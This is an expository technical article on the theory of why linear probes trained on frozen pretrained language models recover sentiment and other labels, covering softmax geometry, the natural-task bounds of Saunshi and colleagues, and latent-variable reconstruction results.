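# Why linear probes on pretrained language models recover ground-truth predictors: the theory

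## Linear probes, pretraining and what recovering the ground truth means

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on the outputs or internal states of a pretrained language model, which is left unchanged. Given a film review, for example, the model computes a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and labels the review positive if the sum exceeds a threshold. Such probes often agree closely with human annotators, even though the model was pretrained without sentiment labels. Since 2020, researchers have proved a series of theorems to try to explain why.

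Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) gave an early example in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, which processes text in order and updates an internal state as it goes, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte. They then froze the network, ran it on labelled IMDB film reviews, and fitted a logistic regression to its final state of 4,096 units to predict sentiment. The regression was 92.88% accurate, and a threshold on just one of those units gave 92.30%.

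### Token prediction and the softmax layer

Modern language models mostly work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. During pretraining, the model receives a context x and assigns a probability to every token y that could fill an open position. GPT models are trained on next-token prediction, where the context is the text before that position, while BERT is trained on masked prediction, where the context is the text on both sides. In *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, Wei, Xie and Ma (2021) write the masked version as P[X_i | X_−i], the distribution of token i given all the others. In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) covers both tasks by letting the context be any observed part of the text that excludes the target.

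The last step is the same in either case. The network turns the context into a hidden state f(x), and each token y has an unembedding vector g(y) of the same length. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the token's logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, so that the results sum to one:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), or for short p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)).

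Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) pointed out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all fit this form. In these models, f is a deep transformer network and g is little more than a lookup table.

Suppose a review ends with "This movie is" and the vocabulary holds only "good", "boring" and "long", with logits 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the probabilities are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The log of the ratio of the probability of "boring" to that of "good" is the difference between their logits, 2, which equals f(x)·(g(boring) − g(good)).

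Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y|x) over the tokens that actually occur. Write p\*(y|x) for the true token distribution. For one context the expected loss is then

−Σ_y p\*(y|x) log p(y|x)
= −Σ_y p\*(y|x) log p\*(y|x) + Σ_y p\*(y|x) log [p\*(y|x) / p(y|x)].

The first term on the second line is the entropy of the true distribution, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's distribution to the true one. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the true token distribution is the unique minimiser.

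In practice, a model's cross-entropy stays above the lowest achievable value, and the pretraining gap ε is the difference. The smallest GPT-2 has 768-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so its softmax layer cannot express every possible distribution. The lowest loss achievable with such a layer may therefore be higher than the entropy, and a theorem has to state which of the two ε is measured from.

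### How researchers train a probe

To build a sentiment probe, a researcher collects N labelled reviews, runs each through the frozen model, and keeps one vector h_i per review together with its label y_i, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The researcher then chooses weights w and an offset b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ_i [y_i log σ(w·h_i + b) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(w·h_i + b))] + α‖w‖²,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns a score into a probability and the last term penalises large weights. This is still standard practice. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies the same recipe to the hidden states at a sentence's last token in open models of the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with α tuned on held-out data.

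The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers. They blocked any training signal from the probes to the network, so training the probes could not change the network. They also noted that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

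The success of these probes is puzzling for two reasons. The pretraining loss depends only on tokens, so the labels played no part in shaping f. A linear classifier is also weak, because it can only divide the space of vectors in two with a flat boundary. If that boundary separates positive reviews from negative ones, the network must already map them to opposite sides of it.

A theory of probes has to explain why pretraining puts information, such as the sentiment of a review, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Saying that the hidden state "contains" the sentiment does not explain this, because the text of the review contains it too. By the data-processing inequality, no later layer can hold more information about the label than the text did. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between the amount of information and its form with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw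 data. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would warn a person of the danger.

A probe might still learn the task itself instead of reading out what the model has already computed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews checks for this. In one of them, Hewitt and Liang's control task, the experimenter replaces the real labels with random ones, which a probe can fit only by memorising. The gap between accuracy on real and random labels tends to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. However, this does not show that pretraining is responsible for a probe's accuracy. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for handwritten digits, its random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%. A fair test therefore compares the pretrained model with a copy whose weights are randomised.

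A successful probe also doesn't establish that the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov describes experiments in which a probe could recover a property that was useless for the model's own task. Testing for use requires an intervention. Radford and colleagues fixed their sentiment unit at a positive or negative value, and the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment. The theorems about linear probes mostly concern the weaker property that the information can be read from the model's representations.

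### Token probabilities, logits and hidden states

A probe can take the token probabilities, the logits or the final hidden state f(x) as input. The logits and the hidden state are nearly interchangeable. Each logit is a linear function of f(x), so a sum of logits with weights v(y) is also a weighted sum of the coordinates of f(x), with weight vector Σ_y v(y) g(y). The converse holds whenever the unembedding vectors g(y) span the representation space.

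Probabilities, unlike logits, are not linear in the hidden state, because the softmax is nonlinear. This doesn't matter when a rule only compares two words. "Good" is more probable than "boring" exactly when its logit is higher, so a linear probe on f(x) can apply the same rule. But suppose a review is positive if "good" and "moving" together are more probable than "boring". If the logits of the three words are a, b and c, the boundary is e^a + e^b = e^c. This surface is curved, so if the three logits can vary freely, no linear probe on the hidden state reproduces it exactly. A proof that a linear function of the probabilities predicts sentiment therefore doesn't by itself show that a linear function of the hidden state does, and the hidden state is where most people put their probes.

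In practice, linear classifiers usually do better with hidden states than with token probabilities. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, tested both on a small GPT-2, using film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A linear classifier on the 768-dimensional hidden state reached 87.5% accuracy, while a classifier given only the probabilities of about 30 task-relevant tokens reached 82.6%. Fine-tuning, which trains the model's own weights further on the labels, reached 91.4%. The result with 30 probabilities is close enough to suggest that the probabilities of a few words capture much of the sentiment signal, but the five-point gap between it and the hidden-state result still needs explaining.

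A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that small probes trained on a frozen Llama-3.2-3B classified sentiment far better than the same model did when prompted, and better than a classifier that used only its logits. But the probes combined hidden states from many tokens and layers, so their advantage over the logits may not come from the last hidden state.

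The choice of layer is a general weakness of the theory. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, observe that the main proofs of linear structure apply only to the last layer, where the softmax formula holds by construction. Yet experiments often find the clearest linear signal in the middle layers, including for sentiment, and nobody has a settled explanation for this.

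### Four meanings of "ground-truth predictor"

To say that a probe recovers the ground truth, one needs a definition of the true labelling rule, and the literature has four.

- The best predictor of the label from the text. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, use the conditional expectation E[Y|X], which has the smallest squared error of any function of the text. Wang uses the Bayes rule, which picks the most probable class given the context.
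- A linear function of the true token distribution, Σ_y v(y) p\*(y|x). For the film review, v could be +1 on "good", −1 on "boring" and 0 elsewhere. Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a rule of this kind, with bounded weights, solves it with small loss.
- A linear function of a latent variable's posterior. Here an unobserved quantity, such as the reviewer's attitude, helps to generate the text, and the label depends on how probable each attitude is once the text is known. This is the definition of Wei and colleagues, whose theorems recover it from the model's output.
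- A function of a "true" model's hidden states or logits. Wu, Lee and Ge (2023), in *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*, suppose that the text itself follows a softmax formula with its own hidden states and word vectors, and that the label is a simple function of these.

Every task has a best predictor, but that predictor can still be wrong often. If annotators split 60 to 40 over an ironic review, the Bayes rule predicts the majority label and is wrong on 40% of such labels. The other three definitions are assumptions about the task and can fail. For example, a label that hardly affects which words come next, such as whether the reviewer saw the film on a weekday, has a best predictor but may be far from any linear function of the token distribution.

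Under the latent-variable definition, the ground truth depends on the probabilities of the reviewer's possible attitudes given the text, not on the reviewer's actual attitude. For example, a text might imply probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 that the reviewer was delighted, lukewarm or hostile. If the rule gives these attitudes weights of 1, 0 and −1, the score is −0.3 and the true label is "negative", even if the reviewer was delighted and expressed it badly.

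This definition agrees with the first under one further condition, that the label depends on the text only through the attitude h. Then P(Y=1|x) = Σ_h P(Y=1|h) P(h|x), which is linear in the posterior, and the Bayes rule is a threshold on that sum. No similar condition makes it agree with the fourth definition. Two "true" models can assign identical probabilities to every token and still have different logits, because adding the same constant to every logit in a context doesn't change the probabilities. A ground truth that depends on the logits can therefore depend on something that can't be inferred from any amount of text.

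In all four cases "truth" means truth under the assumed data-generating process. That process may be a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unobserved states emits the tokens, or the distribution of the training corpus. Such theorems cannot establish that a film is good or that a review is honest. Real tasks may also differ from the corpus. On a large set of Yelp reviews of businesses, the accuracy of Radford and colleagues' classifier levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With all the labels it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier on counts of short word sequences. They suggest that the network had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from product reviews.

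### Good weights may exist without being easy to find

Some theorems prove only that suitable probe weights exist. For example, the main result of Wei and colleagues for linear heads is that some weight vector reproduces the true label on every possible text. This does not establish how many labelled reviews a researcher would need to find that vector. Convexity ensures only that the researcher finds the best weights for the labelled sample, which may be poor weights for new reviews. In 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of 769 reviews whose vectors are in general position, so perfect accuracy on a training set of that size is not evidence that the probe will work on new reviews.

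Lee and colleagues separate the two questions. Their approximation error is the distance between the best predictor and the best linear function of the representation, with unlimited labels. Their estimation error is the additional error from fitting the weights to a finite sample. Wang bounds the excess risk, which is the amount by which the probe's error rate exceeds that of the Bayes rule. This bound also has one part that comes from the representation and remains no matter how many labels are available, and another that shrinks as the labelled sample grows.

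Good weights existed for Radford and colleagues' network, and a probe with a penalty favouring sparse weights could find them from few labels because almost all of the sentiment signal sat in one unit of 4,096. On the Stanford film-review sentences, about a dozen labelled examples were enough to match some earlier systems trained on the full dataset. If the same signal had lain in a direction along which the hidden states barely vary, equally good weights would still have existed, but they would have been very large, and a penalised probe would have needed many more labels to find them. Wang rules this out by assuming that the hidden states vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction and that the best weights are bounded.

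## 2020: reading labels from predicted token probabilities

The line of theorems starts in October 2020, when Saunshi and colleagues proposed that many classification tasks can be rewritten as sentence completion. For example, one can classify a film review by appending "This movie is" and having a language model predict the next word. The model might assign "good" a probability of 6% and "boring" 2% after a favourable review, but 1% and 5% after a hostile one. Predicting "positive" when "good" is more probable than "boring", and "negative" otherwise, classifies both reviews correctly.

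This rule is a linear function of the token distribution, with weights of +1 on "good", −1 on "boring" and 0 on every other token. The weighted sum of the probabilities is 0.04 for the first review and −0.04 for the second, and its sign gives the label. The rule can also include more words, such as "moving" and "superb" with positive weights and "tedious" with a negative one, so that it doesn't depend on any single word being reliable.

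The added phrase helps because it makes the indicative words likely. Without it, the token after a review's final full stop usually starts a new sentence, so "good" has very little probability there. A linear classifier can still use whatever differences remain. For example, "Avoid" is presumably more likely to follow a bad review than a good one.

Classifying by prompting a model and comparing two answer words also uses a rule of this type. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a patient's notes and answers POSITIVE or NEGATIVE. The log-odds of the two answers are approximately a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. Pretraining fixes those weights, whereas a trained probe learns its own from labels. The classifier that Saunshi and colleagues analyse learns its weights from labels, as a probe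 does, but its inputs are token probabilities, which prompting also uses.

### What makes a task natural

For labels of +1 and −1, write the classifier's score on a context x as Σ_y v(y) p\*(y|x), where p\* is the true token distribution. Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some choice of weights, none larger than B in absolute value, keeps the expected loss at or below τ:

min over |v(y)| ≤ B of E_task[ ℓ(Σ_y v(y) p\*(y|x), label) ] ≤ τ.

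The loss ℓ must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the score changes the loss by no more than the same amount. The logistic loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − label × score), both meet this condition, and the hinge loss is easier to calculate by hand. The hinge loss is zero only when the score has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Its average is never smaller than the error rate, because every wrong prediction has a loss of at least 1.

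The two reviews above show how τ and B trade off. With weights of ±1, the scores are ±0.04 and the hinge loss is 0.96. Both reviews are classified correctly, but the loss is barely below the 1 that all-zero weights would give. With weights of ±25, the scores are ±1 and the loss is zero. The same task is therefore both (0.96, 1)-natural and (0, 25)-natural. The rarer the indicative words, the larger B has to be for a given τ.

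Large weights can't remove every kind of loss. If 40% of annotators disagree with the majority on every review, the expected hinge loss is at least 0.8 for any weights. If two reviews with opposite labels have the same next-token distribution, no function of that distribution can separate them. τ therefore includes both label noise and any part of the task that the next-token distribution doesn't reflect.

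The definition has no separate offset because the weights can supply one. Probabilities sum to one, so adding a constant to every weight adds that constant to every score.

### From a pretraining gap to a probe's loss

All of this concerns the true token distribution, which no researcher has. Theorem 4.1 replaces it with the model's. Suppose the model's cross-entropy exceeds the entropy of the true distribution by at most ε, and the task is (τ, B)-natural. Then some linear classifier on the model's token probabilities has an expected loss of at most

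τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

The new quantity γ measures how well the pretraining text covers the task. It is the largest number, up to 1, for which every context x satisfies p_pre(x) ≥ γ p_task(x), where p_pre and p_task are the context's probabilities in the pretraining text and in the task. If the task uses film reviews, and a thousandth of the corpus consists of film reviews with the same distribution as the task's, γ is 0.001. If the task includes a context that never occurs in the pretraining distribution, γ is zero and there is no guarantee.

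The proof keeps the weights v that work for the true distribution and asks how much worse they do on the model's. On a context x, the score changes by

D(x) = Σ_y v(y) [p(y|x) − p\*(y|x)].

Because the loss is 1-Lipschitz, it rises by at most |D(x)|. The extra loss on the task is therefore at most the average of |D(x)| over task contexts, which is at most the square root of the average of D(x)².

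The pretraining gap, however, is an average over pretraining contexts, so the proof has to change distribution. By the definition of γ, no context is more than 1/γ times as common in the task as in the pretraining text. An average of squares over the task is therefore at most 1/γ times the same average over the pretraining text:

E_task[D²] ≤ E_pre[D²] / γ.

What remains is to bound D by the quantity that pretraining minimises. No weight exceeds B, so |D(x)| is at most B times the sum of the absolute errors in the token probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum:

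(Σ_y |p(y|x) − p\*(y|x)|)² ≤ 2 KL(p\* ‖ p).

Averaged over pretraining contexts, the KL divergence is the pretraining gap. So E_pre[D²] ≤ 2B²ε, and putting the pieces together gives the theorem.

Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound only slightly here, far less than the change of distribution does. If two words truly have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the model gives 0.5 to each, the absolute errors sum to 0.2, whose square is 0.0400. Pinsker's upper bound on that square, twice the KL divergence, is 0.0403.

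### How small the gap has to be

If B = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, then √(2B²ε/γ) is about 4.5. A classifier with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1, so a bound of τ + 4.5 is too loose to be informative about the probe. To bring the second term down to 0.1, ε would have to be five millionths of a nat per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithms are natural). With B = 25, as in the example of the two reviews, ε would have to be 625 times smaller, about eight billionths. No practical model is likely to come that close to the entropy of natural text.

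Because the second term is proportional to the square root of ε, halving it means cutting ε to a quarter, and each further reduction in ε is harder to get from training.

The bound is this weak because it has to cover even a model that predicts everything else perfectly and has all its error on reviews. If reviews are a thousandth of the corpus, an average gap of 0.01 would then mean a gap of 10 nats per token on reviews, roughly as bad as guessing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. The definition of γ allows this, although nobody would expect it of a model trained on varied text.

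Saunshi and colleagues answer this worst case with a refined coefficient in Theorem 5.1. The original γ compares how often each context occurs, while the refined one compares the sizes of the model's errors. It is the largest γ̂ for which

E_pre[D²] ≥ γ̂ E_task[D²]

whatever weights v go into D. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged with γ̂ in place of γ. The refined coefficient is never smaller than the original, and it can be much larger. If the model's errors on film reviews are about the same size as its errors elsewhere, for every choice of weights, γ̂ is about 1. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01 the second term is then 0.14 rather than 4.5.

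That makes the theorem far more plausible as an account of real models, but harder to check. Both sides of the inequality depend on the true token distribution, which is unknown for natural text. A researcher can estimate how common film reviews are from a corpus, but has to assume that the model's errors on them are typical.

### A softmax layer with too few dimensions

Another problem with Theorem 4.1 is that it measures ε from the entropy of the true distribution. The loss of a model with a softmax layer as small as GPT-2's may stay far above that entropy even after perfect training. Theorem 4.2 addresses this by describing what such a model still gets right.

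Hold the unembedding vectors g(y) fixed and choose the hidden state for one context that minimises the expected cross-entropy. Setting the derivative with respect to the hidden state to zero gives

Σ_y p(y|x) g(y) = Σ_y p\*(y|x) g(y).

Each side of the equation is an average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's token probabilities on one side and the true probabilities on the other. At the optimum the two averages are equal, even when the model's individual probabilities are wrong.

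A toy model with one-dimensional hidden states illustrates this. Let "good", "boring" and "long" have unembeddings of 1, −1 and 0, and true probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The average unembedding under the true distribution is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The best hidden state is about 0.15, which gives probabilities of 0.38, 0.28 and 0.33. The model gives "long" more than three times its true probability. But the difference between the probabilities of "good" and "boring" is still exactly 0.1, so a sentiment classifier that subtracts one from the other gets the same result as it would from the true probabilities.

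In general, the model's token probabilities and the true ones give the same weighted sum whenever the weights have the form v(y) = λ·g(y) for some vector λ. These weights form the row space of the matrix whose columns are the unembedding vectors, loosely called the span of those vectors. In the toy model, a classifier that put all its weight on "long" would have weights outside this span and would be badly wrong.

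Saunshi and colleagues call the average Σ_y p(y|x) g(y) the conditional mean features. It has as many coordinates as the hidden state, and a linear probe on it with weights λ computes the sum Σ_y v(y) p(y|x) with v(y) = λ·g(y). Theorem 4.2 gives such a probe the same bound as before, τ + √(2B²ε/γ), except that the task must be natural using only weights of the form λ·g(y), and ε is now how far the model's loss is above the lowest loss that the fixed unembedding vectors allow.

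The second change works because of a property of the softmax. Let p₀ be the best distribution the layer can produce for a context. Since p₀ and p\* have the same average unembedding vector, the expected loss of a hidden state with distribution p exceeds the minimum by exactly the KL divergence from p to p₀. The proof can therefore apply Pinsker's inequality to p and p₀, so the bound doesn't include the error that no hidden state could remove.

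The restriction to the span limits which tasks qualify, because tokens with similar unembedding vectors have to get similar weights. This works for sentiment if "good" is close to "great" and not too close to "boring". If "good" and "bad" had nearly the same vector, perhaps because they occur in the same grammatical positions, only a very long λ could separate them, and it would probably put huge weights on other tokens and exceed the limit B.

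### From conditional means to hidden states

Conditional mean features are still not what people usually probe. To reach the hidden state, the argument needs one more assumption, about the softmax's denominator. Write Z(h) = Σ_y exp(h·g(y)) for the partition function, the total that turns exponentiated logits into probabilities. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to h gives the conditional mean features:

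∇ log Z(h) = Σ_y p(y|h) g(y).

Suppose log Z is a quadratic function, ½ h·Ah + b·h + c, for some matrix A, vector b and constant c. Its gradient is Ah + b, so the conditional mean is a linear function of the hidden state plus a constant. Any linear probe on the conditional mean is therefore also a linear probe on the hidden state, so the guarantee applies to the hidden state too.

One reason for the assumption is that if the unembedding vectors behave like many independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then log Z(h) is approximately μ·h + ½ h·Σh plus a constant. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) uses a similar argument to prove that, for word vectors with a Gaussian prior, the partition function is nearly the same across most contexts. Trained unembedding vectors aren't random draws, so the assumption has to be tested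 for a real model.

The quadratic approximation also can't hold everywhere, because log Z grows at most in proportion to the length of h and a quadratic eventually grows faster. In the toy model, log Z is log(1 + e^h + e^−h), which is nearly log 3 + h²/3 when h is close to zero. The quadratic therefore gives a conditional mean of 2h/3. At h = 0.15 this is 0.100, which is right to three decimal places. At h = 3 it is 2, which is impossible for an average of 1, −1 and 0; the actual value is 0.95.

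Saunshi and colleagues measured the misfit on GPT-2 and got 0.28, 0.39 and 0.18 in three tests, where zero would be a perfect fit. The assumption therefore describes GPT-2 only roughly, so the guarantee for hidden states holds only approximately, and the theorem doesn't quantify the error.

They also tried making the assumption true by design. Their alternative pretraining objective, Quad, replaces the log-partition term in the cross-entropy with a quadratic penalty on the logits:

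E[ −f(x)·g(y) + ½ Σ_y′ (f(x)·g(y′))² ].

For fixed unembedding vectors, setting the derivative of the Quad objective to zero shows that the best hidden state is a linear transformation of the true conditional mean Σ_y p\*(y|x) g(y). The guarantee therefore holds for a linear probe on the hidden state without any assumption about Z. The paper reports that Quad performs well on some classification tasks.

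### The GPT-2 experiments

The experiments used the smallest GPT-2, so they are history as far as performance goes, but they remain the most direct test of the theory. The full comparison on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank adds conditional mean features to the results given earlier. The first three rows are linear classifiers on different inputs, and the last is fine-tuning:

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy |
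|---|---|
| Probabilities of at most 30 chosen tokens | 82.6% |
| Conditional mean features | 83.3% |
| Hidden state | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole model | 91.4% |

The first row is the best evidence for the sentence-completion hypothesis. A classifier that uses the probabilities of at most 30 tokens, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, scores within a point of one that uses the 768 conditional mean features. Apparently, most of the sentiment information that is linear in the conditional means is also available from the probabilities of a few sensible words.

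The pattern was similar on AG News, where the task is to sort news stories into four topics. The classifier needs one weighted sum per topic, and indicative words include "sports" and "business". Sentence completion is a less obvious fit for topics than for opinions, so this result extends the hypothesis somewhat. Adding a prompt tended to raise the accuracy of classifiers on token probabilities and conditional means, which is expected if the prompt moves probability onto indicative words. In the theorem, such a prompt allows the same τ with a smaller B.

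These accuracies do not test the square-root bound, because each comes from a single model whose ε is unknown. To test the bound, Saunshi and colleagues compared the language-modelling loss with a classifier's loss and fitted a square-root curve. Better token prediction went with better classification, which supports the direction of the theorem. The fit is weak evidence for the exponent, because many smooth curves look alike over the range that one training run covers.

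In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints during pretraining. The probes predicted 12 properties, such as part of speech, named-entity type and the log-probability of a token. The researchers measured each probe's success by its score minus that of a control probe trained on random labels for each word type. This difference usually rose steadily during pretraining, as one would expect if a smaller ε makes for better probes.

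At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the loss gradient lay along a probe's directions, compared with a random subspace of the same size, and subtracted the same quantity for the control probe. For part of speech and the semantic categories of nouns, this "Concept Energy" peaked clearly once and then declined. For the log-probability of single tokens, it peaked early and rose again later. The earliest clear peak came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger.

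So equal reductions in the loss probably don't help every probe equally. Early in training, ε may fall largely because the model is learning parts of speech, while an equal fall much later may have little to do with them. The bound of Saunshi and colleagues can't reflect this, because ε is a single average over all tokens and contexts. Their refined coefficient depends on the model's actual errors, so it could account for some of the difference, but it would then have to change from one checkpoint to the next.

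### Why hidden states do better than the theory predicts

The theorem that needs the fewest assumptions about a real softmax layer covers conditional mean features, which are 4.2 points less accurate than the hidden state. This doesn't contradict any of the theorems, because they only give upper bounds on the loss. But the theory was meant to explain the hidden state's accuracy, and this theorem doesn't account for those 4.2 points. In one of the paper's other comparisons, the conditional means did as well as the hidden states.

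If log Z were exactly quadratic with an invertible A, each representation would be a linear transformation of the other plus a constant, so the best linear probes on the two would make the same predictions. Any gap could then come only from differences in how well the probes were trained. The gap is therefore another sign that the quadratic assumption fails, and in a way that affects classification.

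Lost information isn't the reason, because different hidden states always have different conditional means as long as log Z is strictly convex, which it is unless the unembedding vectors all lie in a lower-dimensional flat subset of the space. The full set of token probabilities also determines the hidden state. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a paper on reconstructing a hidden prompt from a model's outputs, proves that the logarithms of token probabilities, taken relative to one reference token, are a linear transformation of the hidden state. This transformation can be reversed given enough suitable tokens. A linear classifier on these log-ratios could then match one on the hidden state, using only the model's outputs.

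The probes differ in the scale of their inputs. Suppose a review raises the probability of "unwatchable" from 0.0001 to 0.001. In a weighted sum of probabilities with weights of at most 1, this changes the score by less than 0.001. In a log-ratio it is a change of 2.3 (if the reference token's probability stays the same), as large as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5. Conditional means also change little when the model is already confident. In the toy model, doubling the hidden state from 3 to 6 moves the conditional mean only from 0.95 to 0.998. A probe on the hidden state can use both kinds of difference. This is a plausible reason for the gap, but Saunshi and colleagues do not prove it, since they define natural tasks as linear in the probabilities.

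For some labels, the assumption that the task is natural may itself be wrong. Grammaticality is a likely case, because whether a sentence contained an agreement error probably has little effect on which token comes after the sentence ends. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, corrupted copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained linear probes to tell the originals from the corrupted copies. On standard collections of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, the probes did better than the average log-probability that the model assigned to each sentence's tokens.

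The English-trained probes also worked in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, a probe ranked a random acceptable Swedish sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for log-probability. Log-probability did better than the probes on semantic plausibility, where both sentences are grammatical but one describes an unlikely event.

This shows that a linear probe can find a property that the model's probability for the whole sentence tracks poorly. It doesn't directly test the 2020 theory, because sentence probability is a single number about tokens already seen, while the theory concerns the full distribution of the next token. The best grammaticality probes also mostly used middle layers. Still, a theory in which every recoverable label is a bounded linear function of token probabilities fits plausibility and sentiment better than grammaticality.

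Saunshi and colleagues support the natural-task assumption with experiments but do not derive it from a model of how text is generated. Wei and colleagues instead start from a latent-variable model of text. Wu and colleagues show why the form of the assumption matters by giving cases where good pretraining performance doesn't carry over even to a task with a simple structure.

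## 2020 to 2021: recovering hidden variables with a linear head

A latent-variable model of text can explain why a task is natural in Saunshi and colleagues' sense. If a latent variable such as the reviewer's attitude affects both the tokens and the label, the token distribution depends on the variable's posterior, and under some conditions a linear function can extract that posterior. Several papers from 2020 and 2021 use the same basic idea to prove results of this kind for different forms of pretraining. Some appeared a few months before Saunshi and colleagues' paper.

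### The conditional-independence identity

Let U, V and Z be random variables with finitely many values, and let U and V be independent given Z. Anyone who knows Z then learns nothing more about U from V. In a language model, U could be a missing token, V the rest of the text and Z the latent variable. For every value v,

P(U=u | V=v) = Σ_z P(U=u | Z=z, V=v) P(Z=z | V=v)
= Σ_z P(U=u | Z=z) P(Z=z | V=v).

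The first line averages over the possible values of Z. The second drops V from the first factor, which conditional independence allows. In matrix form,

P[U | V=v] = P[U | Z] · P[Z | V=v],

where P[U | Z] has one column for each value of Z, and that column is the distribution of U given the value.

The distribution of the missing token is therefore a mixture of the columns, and the mixing weights are the posterior of Z. If the columns are linearly independent, only one set of weights can produce a given mixture. The matrix P[U | Z] then has a left inverse M, meaning that M · P[U | Z] is the identity matrix, and

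P[Z | V=v] = M · P[U | V=v].

M doesn't depend on v, so one linear function recovers the posterior for every text. The posterior may still be a very complicated function of the text, but a network that predicts U accurately has already done the nonlinear part of the calculation, even if nobody gave it any information about Z.

### Reconstruction and the number of labels

Lee and colleagues apply this idea to reconstruction, in which a model predicts one part of an input, X₂, from the rest, X₁, and minimises the squared error. The best prediction is the conditional mean ψ\*(X₁) = E[X₂ | X₁]. If X₂ is a single token, written as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, this mean is its probability distribution given X₁.

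Assume first that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the label Y, which has k possible values. Then

E[X₂ | X₁] = Σ_y P(Y=y | X₁) E[X₂ | Y=y].

This is the same identity with means in place of distributions. If the k vectors E[X₂ | Y=y] are linearly independent, a linear function of ψ\* gives every class probability exactly.

One of the paper's examples has a label Y of +1 or −1, which we assume are equally likely. Given Y, X₁ is Gaussian with mean Yμ₁ and X₂ is Gaussian with mean Yμ₂, both with independent unit-variance noise. The best predictor of Y from X₁ is tanh(μ₁·X₁), an S-shaped function that no linear probe on X₁ can match. The best reconstruction of X₂ from X₁ is tanh(μ₁·X₁) μ₂, so a linear probe on the reconstruction with weights μ₂/‖μ₂‖² recovers tanh(μ₁·X₁) exactly. A probe can do better on the reconstruction than on X₂ itself because the reconstruction leaves out the noise in X₂,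 which X₁ doesn't predict.

The formula also limits how many labels the probe needs. With two classes and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every ψ\*(x) has 50,000 coordinates but lies on a single line segment between two points. Lee and colleagues prove that, with n labelled examples, the excess risk is at most of order

kσ²/n,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ² measures the noise in the labels. The number of labels needed for a given error therefore grows with the number of classes, and not with the vocabulary or the size of the network. This version of the theorem assumes enough unlabelled data to learn ψ\* perfectly.

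Exact conditional independence is rare in practice, Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The two halves of a favourable film review usually discuss the same film, so they stay dependent even when the label is known. To allow for this, the paper adds a second latent variable Z with m values, such as the identity of the film, and measures the dependence that remains:

ε_CI² = E‖ E[X₂ | X₁] − E[ E[X₂ | Y, Z] | X₁ ] ‖².

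The first term inside the norm is the best prediction of X₂ from X₁. The second is the prediction from inferring Y and Z from X₁ and then using only Y and Z to predict X₂. If the two terms are always equal, ε_CI is zero.

The main theorem bounds the excess risk, again ignoring logarithmic factors, by

σ²d/n + ε_CI²/β² + ε_pre²/β².

Here d is the number of coordinates of X₂, and ε_pre² is the squared error of the learned reconstruction relative to ψ\*. The factor β is small when X₂ depends weakly on Y and Z. More labels reduce only the first term. The other two remain while the representation is frozen, and Lee and colleagues suggest that removing them might require fine-tuning.

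If the probe uses only the top km principal components of the representation, km replaces d in the first term. With two sentiments and 1,000 films, km is 2,000. A more detailed Z brings ε_CI closer to zero but requires more labels, and X₂ must have at least km coordinates to distinguish all the combinations.

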